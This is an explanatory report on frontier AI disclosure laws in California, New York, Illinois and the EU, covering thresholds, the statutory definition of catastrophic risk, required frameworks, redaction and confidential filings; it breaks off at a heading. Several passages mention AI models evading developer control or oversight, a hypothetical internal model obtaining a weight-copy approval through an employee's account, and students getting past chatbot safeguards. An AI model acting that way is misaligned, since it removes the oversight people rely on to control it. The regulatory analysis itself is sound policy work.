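# Public reporting of catastrophic-risk safeguards by frontier AI developers: what must be disclosed and how compliance is checked

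## The laws and the terms they use

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called by its bill number, SB 53) has required the biggest of these companies to publish how they assess and limit the risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. New York and Illinois have since adopted close copies, and the European Union regulates the same companies under its AI Act.

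Developers hold most of the evidence about their models' risks, and the laws respond to that imbalance. A developer tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and it alone knows how well it protects the model from theft. Outsiders can question a released model, but they cannot inspect the test results, the security arrangements or the models that a company uses only in-house. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis from September, quotes an expert report on this point, which states that the laboratories "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". The expert report also gives the example of the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

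Before 2026, the major developers voluntarily published safety policies and "model cards" or "system cards" describing individual models. But the legislature found that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, and the committee's staff noted that the cards varied enough in depth to make some models look safer than others when they were not.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill would have required developers to have safety protocols and a working shutdown capability before training a very large model. It would also have required outside auditors, created a state Board of Frontier Models, and forbidden the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most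 expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe, and asked for rules based more firmly on evidence.

Newsom then commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. People usually sum up its principle as "trust but verify", meaning that companies describe their own safeguards and outsiders get some means of checking the description. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, used the phrase for the July amendments that turned the group's recommendations into bill text. In a passage that the Office of Senator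 Scott Wiener quoted in a press release, the Working Group wrote that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown since March 2025. For this it relied on what developers had chosen to report about sudden gains in capability.

The legislature then removed much of the bill's "verify" half. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described a version with annual third-party audits from 2030 and public release of the risk assessments for models in internal use. By September, the legislature had dropped the audits and made the internal-use summaries confidential filings with the state. It had also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first state with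 a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency.

### The other laws and their dates

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in a form much closer to SB 1047, including a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and A&O Shearman (2025) relayed reports that lawmakers had agreed to make changes she wanted when they returned in January. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the operative article with one that uses California's definitions and thresholds, and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The new text applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

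Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. From that date, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a later date, 1 January 2028, for the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor. Illinois will therefore require the audit that California removed from its own bill, two years earlier than California had planned.

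The European Union's AI Act is a general law on artificial intelligence. One part of it covers general-purpose models and sets extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". These duties began to apply in August 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which sets out measures that a developer can adopt to show compliance. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding whether or not a company signs.

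| Law | Enacted | Takes effect | Training computation that brings a model in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended in 2026 | 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | More than 10^26 operations |
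| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2025 | 10^25 operations as the default test for systemic risk |

### Which companies the laws reach

All three state laws sort companies by two numbers, the first of which is the amount of computation used to train a model. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total. That total includes later rounds of training that the developer applies to an existing model. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer".

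A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a company-wide document describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and must summarise their risk assessments in a transparency report for each new model. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but these can contain much less. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

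Revenue is an odd measure of danger because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a model as capable as any on the market and still fall below the revenue threshold. The computation test misses small models, which can also be dangerous. Newsom named this weakness in his veto, but SB 53 kept the 10^26 figure from the bill he rejected. The legislature added a review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but any change needs a new statute. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

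The European threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models. It is also less rigid, because the regulator may consider other criteria, such as the size of the training data, results on capability tests or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also flag a model that falls below the threshold.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in SB 53 hangs on the phrase "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of the words. The statutory text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, combines a test of scale with a test of conduct, and a risk must satisfy both. (The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists the scale of harm and the types of conduct as four alternatives, which would make the law far broader than it is.)

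The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The developer need not be the sole cause. "Work" covers developing, storing, using and deploying the model, so the definition can apply even if a company never releases it. The harm must arise from a single incident. The July draft had also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct". Without those words, a hundred separate thefts of $20 million each would probably not meet the definition, even though they total $2 billion.

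On conduct, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- **Weapons assistance.** The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A human being may be fully in charge; it is enough that the model helps.
- **Unsupervised attacks and crimes.** The model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. Theft includes fraud by false pretences.
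- **Evasion of control.** The model escapes the control of its developer or its user. No crime is necessary, but the harm must still reach the statutory scale.

Four exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's gives the same answer. This exclusion follows the Working Group's advice to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what a search engine already creates. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, and the third covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Fourth, a fall in share value does not count as property damage. If an attack reduced a company's market value by $5 billion and did $200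 million of damage to its systems, only the $200 million would count.

### Cyberattacks with a human in charge

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover the risk of a cyberattack in which people meaningfully supervise the model, however large the damage. Suppose that a criminal group breaks into a chain of hospitals, using a frontier model to find weaknesses and write the attack code, and causes more than $1 billion in damage. The group's members choose the targets, read the results at each stage and decide what to do next. The risk of such an attack falls outside the definition because the model has not acted without meaningful human supervision or evaded anyone's control, and the definition covers assistance only with weapons of the four listed types.

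The drafting history supports this reading. The July version covered any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human involvement. The enacted version drops "assist" and adds such a condition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* likewise called the category "autonomous cyberattack" in its summary of the bill.

A lawyer for the state could argue the opposite, but the argument would be weak. It would rest on the legislature's findings, which mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of malicious use, and on SB 53's instruction to construe it liberally in line with its purposes. Courts do not normally use a general finding to cancel an express condition, least of all one that lawmakers added while removing the broader wording.

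An attacker may type one instruction and leave an AI agent, a model that carries out a long series of actions by itself, to complete the whole break-in overnight. It is unclear whether this counts as "meaningful" oversight, because the statute does not define the word. The statute also does not require the overseer to be well-intentioned. Read literally, the definition covers an attacker who lets the model run but not one who supervises it closely. New York and Illinois copied the language, so the same gap exists in all three states. A developer may still assess and publish the risk of human-directed hacking, but the state definition does not compel it to. An account of its safeguards that left out this risk would tell the public little about a common form of misuse.

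### Three kinds of security

Discussions of AI security often slide between three different problems, each with its own adversary.

**Protecting the model from theft.** A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They can be copied like any other computer file. Someone who obtains them can run the model on other machines, without the developer's monitoring, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which covers dishonest employees as well as outside hackers. The requirement is limited to unreleased weights because anyone can already download the ones a developer has published.

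**Preventing users from misusing the model.** The adversary here is a customer with ordinary access. The committee's staff described an exercise at MIT in which students without specialised training got around chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens. Developers usually defend against misuse by training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and closing suspicious accounts. The statute treats this problem mainly as one of weapons assistance.

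**Keeping the model from attacking others.** An AI agent with access to tools may break into a computer system while pursuing a task its developer gave it, without a thief or malicious customer being involved. The statute covers this under unsupervised attacks and evasion of control. A framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

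A developer can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. Protecting the weights doesn't stop a customer from asking the model for help with a pathogen, and filtering customers' requests doesn't help once a thief is running the model elsewhere. Neither measure necessarily restrains an agent working inside the developer's own data centre. The statutory terms are easy to confuse, because "cybersecurity practices" in the list of framework topics refers to guarding the weights, while "cyberattack" in the definition of catastrophic risk refers to something the model itself does. A company can therefore describe its cybersecurity accurately and at length without disclosing whether its models can carry out cyberattacks.

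## What must be published and what may be withheld

The signed text of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a company-wide frontier AI framework and a transparency report for each new model. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models in-house.

### The frontier AI framework

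A large developer must write a framework, implement it, comply with it and post it prominently on its website. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. Building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework.
2. Setting and assessing the thresholds by which the company judges whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. There may be several tiers.
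3. Applying mitigations, meaning safeguards that reduce the risk, on the basis of those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.
5. Using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations.
6. Revising the framework, including the criteria that trigger a revision and the way the company decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report.
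7. Securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Setting up internal governance to make sure that the company carries out these processes.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

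The company first sets a threshold, the level of ability it would consider dangerous, such as the ability to guide someone with a biology degree through making a pathogen. It tests each new model against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the company adds mitigations, and somebody has to review whether they are good enough before deployment. The framework must also cover this review for extensive internal use, because a company can run a powerful model on its own systems long before releasing it.

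SB 53 requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that changes nothing is enough. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material", require advance notice or approval, or set a standard for the justification. A developer could weaken a safeguard on 1 March, work under the weaker rule immediately, and publish the change on 31 March, citing competitive pressure. The law also does not require a list of changes or an archive of old versions, so readers must find the differences themselves.

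The 30-day rule makes it much harder to drop a published commitment quietly. A company that removes a safeguard from its framework has to give a public reason, which critics can dispute.

### How little the text fixes

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject on the list, but for most of them it sets no minimum for what the developer must do. An earlier version of the bill required a "safety and security protocol" that set out the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the official digest of that version, reproduced on CalMatters Digital Democracy's bill-tracking page *SB 53* (2025). The final text dropped the phrase "in specific detail".

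The legislature's findings still call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the section on frameworks prescribes no common test or format. One developer can report how often a model answers dangerous questions correctly, and another can report the opinion of a panel of biologists. A reader would struggle to tell from the two documents which model is more dangerous.

Suppose one company keeps its weights on machines with no internet connection, searches staff as they leave the building and records every attempt to read a file. A second company lets any of 300 engineers copy the weights with a manager's permission. Each can satisfy the cybersecurity item by describing its practice accurately. The second has a security problem, but it hasn't broken the rule on what a framework must contain.

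A developer is legally required to comply with the framework it writes. A promise to have two people approve every copy of the weights therefore creates a specific legal duty, while a promise of "robust access controls" binds the company to very little, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. There is some pressure to be specific, but it comes from reputation rather than from the list of ten subjects. Customers and journalists can recognise a thin framework, and the major developers were publishing frameworks before any law required them to.

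The cybersecurity item is also narrow, covering only unreleased model weights. It still applies after launch to a model that customers use through the developer's servers, because those customers never receive the weights. It does not cover customers' data, training code, or the filters that stop users from getting dangerous answers. A thorough developer will probably describe how it protects these as well, but the item does not require it to.

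None of the ten subjects mentions biology, but the definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. A framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so it must cover biology if the developer's models could plausibly give such help. The mitigation item requires the developer to describe how it responds when a model crosses a threshold. SB 53 does not specify which experiments to run, what level of ability counts as dangerous, or whether the response should be a filter, a restriction on who may use the model, or a decision not to release it.

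The item on third parties is similarly loose. A developer that never uses outside testers could probably satisfy it by truthfully saying so in one sentence. Although "using third parties" can be read to presuppose some use, the legislature could easily have said so if it had wanted to require outside testing, and it had just removed an audit requirement from the same bill.

### The transparency report

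Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. For a developer below the $500 million revenue threshold, the report needs only seven things:

- the address of the company's website;
- a way for a person to communicate with the company;
- the model's release date;
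- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

None of this shows the public how dangerous the model is. A laboratory with $300 million in revenue could release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and publish a complete report without saying whether it had tested the model for help with pathogens. The item on restrictions comes closest, since a ban on weapons work would appear there. But a ban in the terms of use is a rule for customers and doesn't show what the model would do for a customer who ignored it.

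A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework for this model. Under the last requirement, if the framework calls for stronger safeguards above a certain threshold, a developer whose model crosses that threshold should state in the report, at least in outline, that it applied them.

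The word "summaries" again leaves the amount of detail to the developer. A hundred pages on one model would satisfy the duty, but two might be enough if they were accurate. Developers can put the required information in a system card instead of a separate document, so companies that already published system cards could keep their format and add whatever was missing.

The transparency report is due when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition does not require a release to the general public, so giving a model to a dozen paying customers appears to be enough. Giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for testing is not deployment, so a developer can arrange outside tests before it has to publish anything. A model used only inside the company never triggers a transparency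 report, however capable it is.

Developers also have considerable control over when an update triggers a new report. The statute requires one for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the phrase, and the developer's framework must describe how the company decides that a model has changed enough. A developer that sets a high threshold could release a series of improvements under the report written for the original version, though it would have to publish the threshold, and readers could object to it.

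### Redaction

SB 53 lets a developer make redactions to either document that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another federal or state law. In hypothetical cases, a developer might cite cybersecurity to withhold the names of the machines that store its weights, or public safety to withhold the laboratory steps that a model got right in a test. It could also withhold its method for training a filter as a trade secret, or the results of a government agency's classified tests of the model on national security grounds.

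A developer cannot lawfully remove a bad test result just because it would embarrass the company or worry customers. However, the trade-secret ground can be read broadly, and a company could argue that detailed results would show rivals how far its research has progressed. The developer itself decides whether a redaction is justified when it publishes, and SB 53 does not require an official to approve the redaction in advance.

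A developer that redacts information must also describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years. It might explain, for example, that it removed a paragraph about the storage of weights for cybersecurity reasons. The developer has to describe the redaction only as far as the concern behind it allows. If admitting that a certain safeguard exists would itself help an attacker, the developer may be entitled to say less, or perhaps nothing.

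These rules have a large gap because they cover only text that a developer writes and then removes. If a developer writes a detailed account of how it secures its model weights and redacts half of it, it must tell the public that something is missing and keep the full text. If it writes only a general account, it has nothing to redact, so readers aren't told that there is more, even though they see about the same amount in both cases.

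A lawyer could argue that SB 53 does not let a developer leave its detailed internal procedures out of the framework it publishes. The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" and requires the developer to publish it. On this reading, the detailed procedures are part of the framework, and omitting them amounts to redacting them without notice. The argument's weakness is that the developer must publish a document that "describes how" it approaches each subject, and a description is normally shorter than the thing it describes. This narrower reading of the duty seems more likely to prevail, partly because the legislature abandoned a draft that required specific detail.

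### Who receives what

The public gets a developer's framework and transparency reports, except for redacted parts. The state gets some further material in confidence, and all other information about the developer's safeguards stays inside the company.

The main confidential document is the summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of the developer's models. A large developer must send this to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer chooses the alternative schedule and informs the office in writing. The text doesn't require the office to agree, so a company could choose to send a summary every six months and defend that as reasonable.

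Internal use can be risky because employees may work with a model that has fewer restrictions than the public version, and because a developer may let its models write code or run experiments on the same systems that hold its weights. SB 53 requires the developer to describe its general approach to these risks in its public framework, as the last of the ten subjects. The developer reports its findings only to the state, in summary form.

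Under the reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the office must restrict access to these summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them with an ordinary records request. The same section allows the office to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention internal-use summaries in that list. The office's yearly public report covers incidents and need not include anything about the summaries, even in aggregated form. A warning in a summary could therefore stay with a few officials unless some other power allows them to share it.

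Like the public, state officials have no routine access to the redacted parts of a framework, which may include details of how a company protects its model weights. Companies must keep the unredacted information for five years, presumably so that the Attorney General can demand it in an investigation, but the publication section contains no procedure for handing it over.

A company may keep much of the most useful evidence private, including full risk assessments, raw test results, file access logs, and internal procedures that its framework describes only in general terms. It may show this material to an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement, but SB 53 does not require it to.

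### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act copies the ten subjects and the two-level transparency report almost word for word. But it requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, rather than how it "approaches" each one, and this change could be important. "Handles" refers to what a company does, while "approaches" could also describe an intention, and "in detail" makes a vague framework harder to defend.

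The original New York law went further in some respects. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the earlier "safety and security protocol" had to specify protections against critical harm, describe cybersecurity measures, detail testing procedures and designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that this version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendment addressed her complaint by adopting California's list, which defines the document's topics more clearly but leaves the choice of safeguards just as open.

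New York also gives its regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, broader powers. A developer needs the office's agreement to depart from quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. It can also make rules, including ones that add publication duties or require developers to send it their frameworks. The office could therefore close some of the gaps found in California's text without a new New York statute.

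Illinois follows California's wording on the framework but also requires large developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then collect the results from many models automatically. The Act does not prescribe common tests, though, so results for different models may not be comparable.

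The Illinois Act sets no separate start date for the transparency-report duty, so it presumably begins when most of the Act takes effect, a year before the framework duty. During that year, a large developer would have to summarise risk assessments conducted under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. This will make little difference to companies that already publish a framework for California. From 2028, Illinois will give independent auditors access to the unredacted versions of published documents, which nobody outside the company routinely sees in California.

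### The European Union's Code

The EU's Code of Practice reverses California's priorities by giving the regulator the full documents and the public a summary at most. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to few companies. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed it would cover between 5 and 15 providers, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

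A company that signs the Code commits to writing two main documents. One is a Safety and Security Framework, which resembles the framework California requires but has more specific contents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the signatory to define tiers of systemic risk, justify its criteria for accepting a risk, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. California doesn't require this forecast, which would help a government prepare for a more dangerous model.

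The Code does not fix exact safeguards either, and it accepts a "high-level description" of many measures. But it sets standards that SB 53 lacks. The framework must be "state-of-the-art" and is meant to ensure that systemic risks are acceptable. If a company finds that a model's risks are not, it commits to adding safeguards and assessing the model again. The Code also lists risks that every signatory must assess, including help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks, whereas SB 53 covers biological risks through its definition of catastrophic risk.

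The other document is the model report, which records how the signatory assessed and reduced the risks of one model and why it decided to go ahead. The signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it places the model on the European market, and it reports its measures and processes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The AI Office also gets unredacted access to the framework and every update within five business days of the signatory confirming them. EU law requires the AI Office to keep this information confidential.

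Measure 10.2 of the Code requires a signatory to publish a summarised version of its framework and model reports if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. A signatory need not publish a model report summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model.

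People can disagree about whether this condition is met. A company could argue that the AI Office already has the complete document, so telling the public would make no one safer. Outside researchers could answer that they find mistakes in published assessments, and that other developers copy safeguards they read about. Either argument could be right for a particular model, and the company decides first.

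A different chapter of the Code covers more basic facts about a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that under this chapter, signatories give documentation to the AI Office on request and to companies that build on the model, but the Code only recommends that they publish it. California requires developers to publish comparable facts, such as a model's intended uses.

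The European arrangement depends heavily on the regulator's capacity to read what it receives. The chairs of the drafting groups urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that its employees were constantly working to urgent deadlines. In California, anyone with time and expertise can examine a published framework, but nobody outside the company can examine the parts it withholds. A company subject to both sets of rules may well use one framework for both. EU officials could then read passages that California officials cannot, and European citizens would learn more from the California publication than from what the Code guarantees them.

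| | California SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Framework; transparency report for each model; summaries of internal-use risk | The same | The same, plus an annual audit report from 2028 | Framework; model report for each model |
| Required detail | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects; summaries of risk assessments | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects; summaries of risk assessments | As in California, with machine-readable summaries | Justified risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts of the next tier; full record of each model's assessment |
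| Recipient | Public; Office of Emergency Services for internal-use summaries | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services for internal-use summaries | Public; state emergency management agency for internal-use summaries | AI Office |
| Public version | Whole framework and transparency report, apart from redactions | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it | A summary, if and as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
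| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | The same | The same | None in the framework that the AI Office sees; the public summary may omit details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| Update rule for the framework | Yearly review; material changes public within 30 days, with a justification | The same | The same | Assessment every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework; updates carry a changelog and reach the AI Office within five business days |

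### An example with two safeguards

Suppose a large frontier developer in California has two safeguards. It requires two employees to approve any copying of its unreleased weights, so that one dishonest engineer cannot steal them alone. It also screens biology questions with a classifier, a smaller model that reads each request and blocks those that look like attempts to make a weapon. The company sells access to its main model through its own servers. The table sorts statements the company might write about these measures.

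| Statement by the developer | Where it belongs | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| We control who can copy unreleased weights, and no employee can do so alone. | Framework, weight security | Public |
| These are the servers that hold the weights, and these job titles can approve a copy. | Framework, if the company includes it | Redaction allowed for cybersecurity, with a notice |
| We applied our weight-security rules to this model. | Transparency report, steps taken under the framework | Public, in summary |
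| A model that we use for programming could have obtained the second approval through an employee's account. | Assessment of risk from internal use | State only, in summary |
| We test whether a model can help create a biological weapon, and we screen requests if it can. | Framework, thresholds and mitigations | Public |
| This model reached our biology threshold, and two outside groups tested it. | Transparency report, results and outside evaluators | Public, in summary |
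| The classifier blocks requests that contain these terms or score above this level. | Framework or transparency report, if the company includes it | Redaction allowed for public safety or trade secrets, with a notice |
| Forty of our researchers use the model without the classifier, and we have assessed the danger. | Assessment of risk from internal use | State only, in summary |

The approval log and the examples the company used to train the classifier stay internal. They are not in the table because no document has to contain them.

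The company in this example chose to state publicly that no employee acting alone can copy the weights. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to securing the weights, but a sentence about "strict internal controls" would probably be enough. Such a sentence is riskier under New York's law, which requires detail, because a rule that governs every copy of the weights is hard to dismiss as minor.

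The framework's wording also matters when the company later changes a safeguard. Suppose engineers find the rule slow and the company reduces the number of approvers from two to one, which makes the weights easier to steal. If the framework mentions two approvers, the change is probably a material modification, and the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Until it amends the framework, it would also be breaking a rule it has a legal duty to follow. If the framework mentions only strict internal controls, the company can argue that nothing in the document has changed, and the public does not find out about the weaker rule.

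Suppose the company's own tests show that the classifier misses 4 of every 100 dangerous requests. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the results of its risk assessments but does not specify whether the summary needs figures. The company might truthfully write only that the classifier "substantially reduces" the risk. It could also include the figure in its report and then redact it, arguing that publishing it would encourage attackers to keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would need 25 attempts on average. The counter-argument is that a determined attacker will keep trying anyway, while an outside expert who sees the figure can tell that the classifier needs a second defence, such as closing accounts after repeated blocked requests. Under SB 53, the company weighs these arguments itself when it publishes.

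If the company had signed the EU Code, the AI Office would see its framework without redactions. The company's model report would also have to document the classifier as part of the case that the model's biological risk is acceptable. European readers would be entitled to at most a high-level description of the safeguard, and only under the condition in Measure 10.2.

The company's revenue has the biggest effect on what it must disclose. If it and its affiliates had earned $400 million in the preceding year instead of more than $500 million, California would not require a framework or risk summaries from it. It would still have to publish the seven basic facts about its model, including any general ban on weapons work, but it could withhold both safeguards entirely.

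## Three views of mandatory disclosure

SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards and, to a large extent, how much they write about them. Supporters think this is the right way to start regulating a technology that changes so quickly. Some critics think disclosure achieves little unless outsiders audit the companies and the law sets minimum safety duties. Other critics would rather rely on voluntary commitments, or on one federal law, than on mandates from several states.

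These camps overlap a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic have each backed state disclosure rules, called for stronger ones, and proposed that a federal law override some state law. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, has published both a defence of mandatory transparency and an appeal to the industry to solve its own problems.

### Disclosure as the starting point

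One argument for SB 53 is that detailed rules quickly go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". A law written in 2023 might have required certain tests of whether a chatbot answers questions about pathogens, and those tests would have been little use against AI agents that break into networks by themselves. Under SB 53, a developer can update its own tests and thresholds without waiting for the legislature.

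Critics of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, warned that its fixed computation threshold could become obsolete, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank. SB 53 has the same kind of threshold, but a badly placed one does less damage because a company covered unnecessarily has to publish only some documents. Under SB 1047, the same company might have had to hire an auditor or keep a model off the market.

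Disclosure also produces evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. If five developers reported over two years that the same trick defeats the same kind of biology filter, a legislature could require something better with more confidence than it could have had in 2025.

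This approach comes from the Joint California Policy Working Group (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which aimed to reduce material risks while recognizing the importance of innovation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* stresses that SB 53 requires repeated reporting. It describes the annual reviews, quarterly summaries and incident reports as "a continuous feedback loop", which lets regulators see how a company's practice changes and ask why.

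Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, puts more weight on competition. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI要監控訓練AI，法案補什麼* that when Anthropic published its framework under the law, it argued that voluntary safety promises need a public minimum that outsiders can track, because companies may otherwise change their promises under competitive pressure. An expensive safeguard puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals quietly drop theirs, and SB 53's rules on changing a framework make it harder to drop safeguards quietly.

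Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 essay, gives one of the clearest accounts of how mandatory disclosure is supposed to change what companies do, though it rejects the theory. In theory, investors and customers leave a company that reveals bad practice, shareholders and the public demand reform, and other companies behave well for fear of damaging their reputations, all without much direct intervention by the state. The essay traces this theory back through securities regulation, environmental law and consumer protection, and accepts that it has allowed governments to act where anything more intrusive was politically impossible. California fits that pattern, since SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed. New York and Illinois then copied much of SB 53.

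The law's supporters do not claim that disclosure will be enough. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and say that more should follow. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They defend starting with publication, on the view that better rules will follow from it. They also think the present law leaves much to settle, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

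Several people behind this approach have since moved to organisations with a direct stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California Report and contributed to the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic. Another contributor, Michael Chen, is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, is at OpenAI.

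### Audits and minimum safety duties

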